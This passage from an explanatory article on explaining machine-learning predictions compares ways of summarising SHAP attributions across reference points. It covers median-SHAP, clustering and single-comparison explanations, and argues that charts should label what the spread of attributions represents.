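Ter-Minassian and colleagues tested median-SHAP on data from 500 heart-attack patients and 198 breast cancer patients. They trained one model to predict survival time and a second to predict whether a patient's predicted time was above the median. They then compared the median-SHAP and SHAP attributions for the first model with the SHAP attributions for the second. Median-SHAP came closer for three of the four features in each dataset. Using it instead of SHAP reduced the mean difference for age from 7.84 to 1.87 on their scale, but increased the size of the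 difference for congestive heart failure from −0.54 to −1.03.

This is modest evidence. The second model divides patients at the median, which favours a method that measures from the median. The reported differences are also averages across patients, so a small difference may result from positive and negative values cancelling out.

### What each summary keeps

| Summary | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|
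| Mean | The exact total against the mean prediction, and a simple confidence interval | Opposite signs and the size of typical comparisons |
| Median-SHAP | The exact total against the median prediction, and resistance to extreme values | Patterns in a minority of references |
| Clusters | Several patterns and how common each one is | Variation within clusters |
| Plot of every comparison | The signs and spread for each feature | Brevity, and which attributions occur together |
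| One comparison | A concrete case to compare with | Any sign of how typical that case is |

Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, argue for the last option. They explain a house's predicted price by comparing it with one similar house, as estate agents do. In their example, having 430 fewer square feet lowers the price by $27,000. The marginal payoff assigned −$97,000 to the same house's 1,360 square feet, but its chart did not show the floor area used for comparison.

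Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they give up the uncertainty estimates that a distribution of references provides. They consider their method robust to the choice of pair because random and similar pairs both averaged about $190 per square foot. But the standard deviation for similar pairs was about $139. Although some of this spread reflects differences between the houses being explained, a second comparable house could still give a noticeably different answer. Presenting two or three comparisons with different results would keep the explanation concrete and show the reader that the choice of pair matters.

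Merrick and Taly suggest checking the spread of the attributions before relying on their mean, using a plot, the variance and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the values. This spread reflects differences between references, so drawing more references does not remove it. Readers can easily confuse it with uncertainty about the calculation. *RoSHAP* (2026), for example, also summarises attributions as distributions, but obtains them by recomputing on resampled data.

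The label on a chart should therefore say what the spread represents, and preferably what to do about it. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested displays of uncertain staffing forecasts. One participant asked what to do with the uncertainty, and another's answer was to plan extra staff for days with uncertain absences. Those displays showed forecasts, but readers may ask the same question about a spread of attributions. For the bicycle model, a caption could say that 9 p.m. is busier than some hours and quieter than others, and ask the reader to choose which hours to compare it with.

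Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, which includes the reference distribution, the number of references and, where feasible, estimates of the variance due to sampling. A report on the bicycle model could meet all of these requirements and still give the hour's attribution as 3 rentals without mentioning that this figure averages opposite effects. Two more columns could show the share of comparisons in which each feature raised the prediction and the share in which it lowered it.
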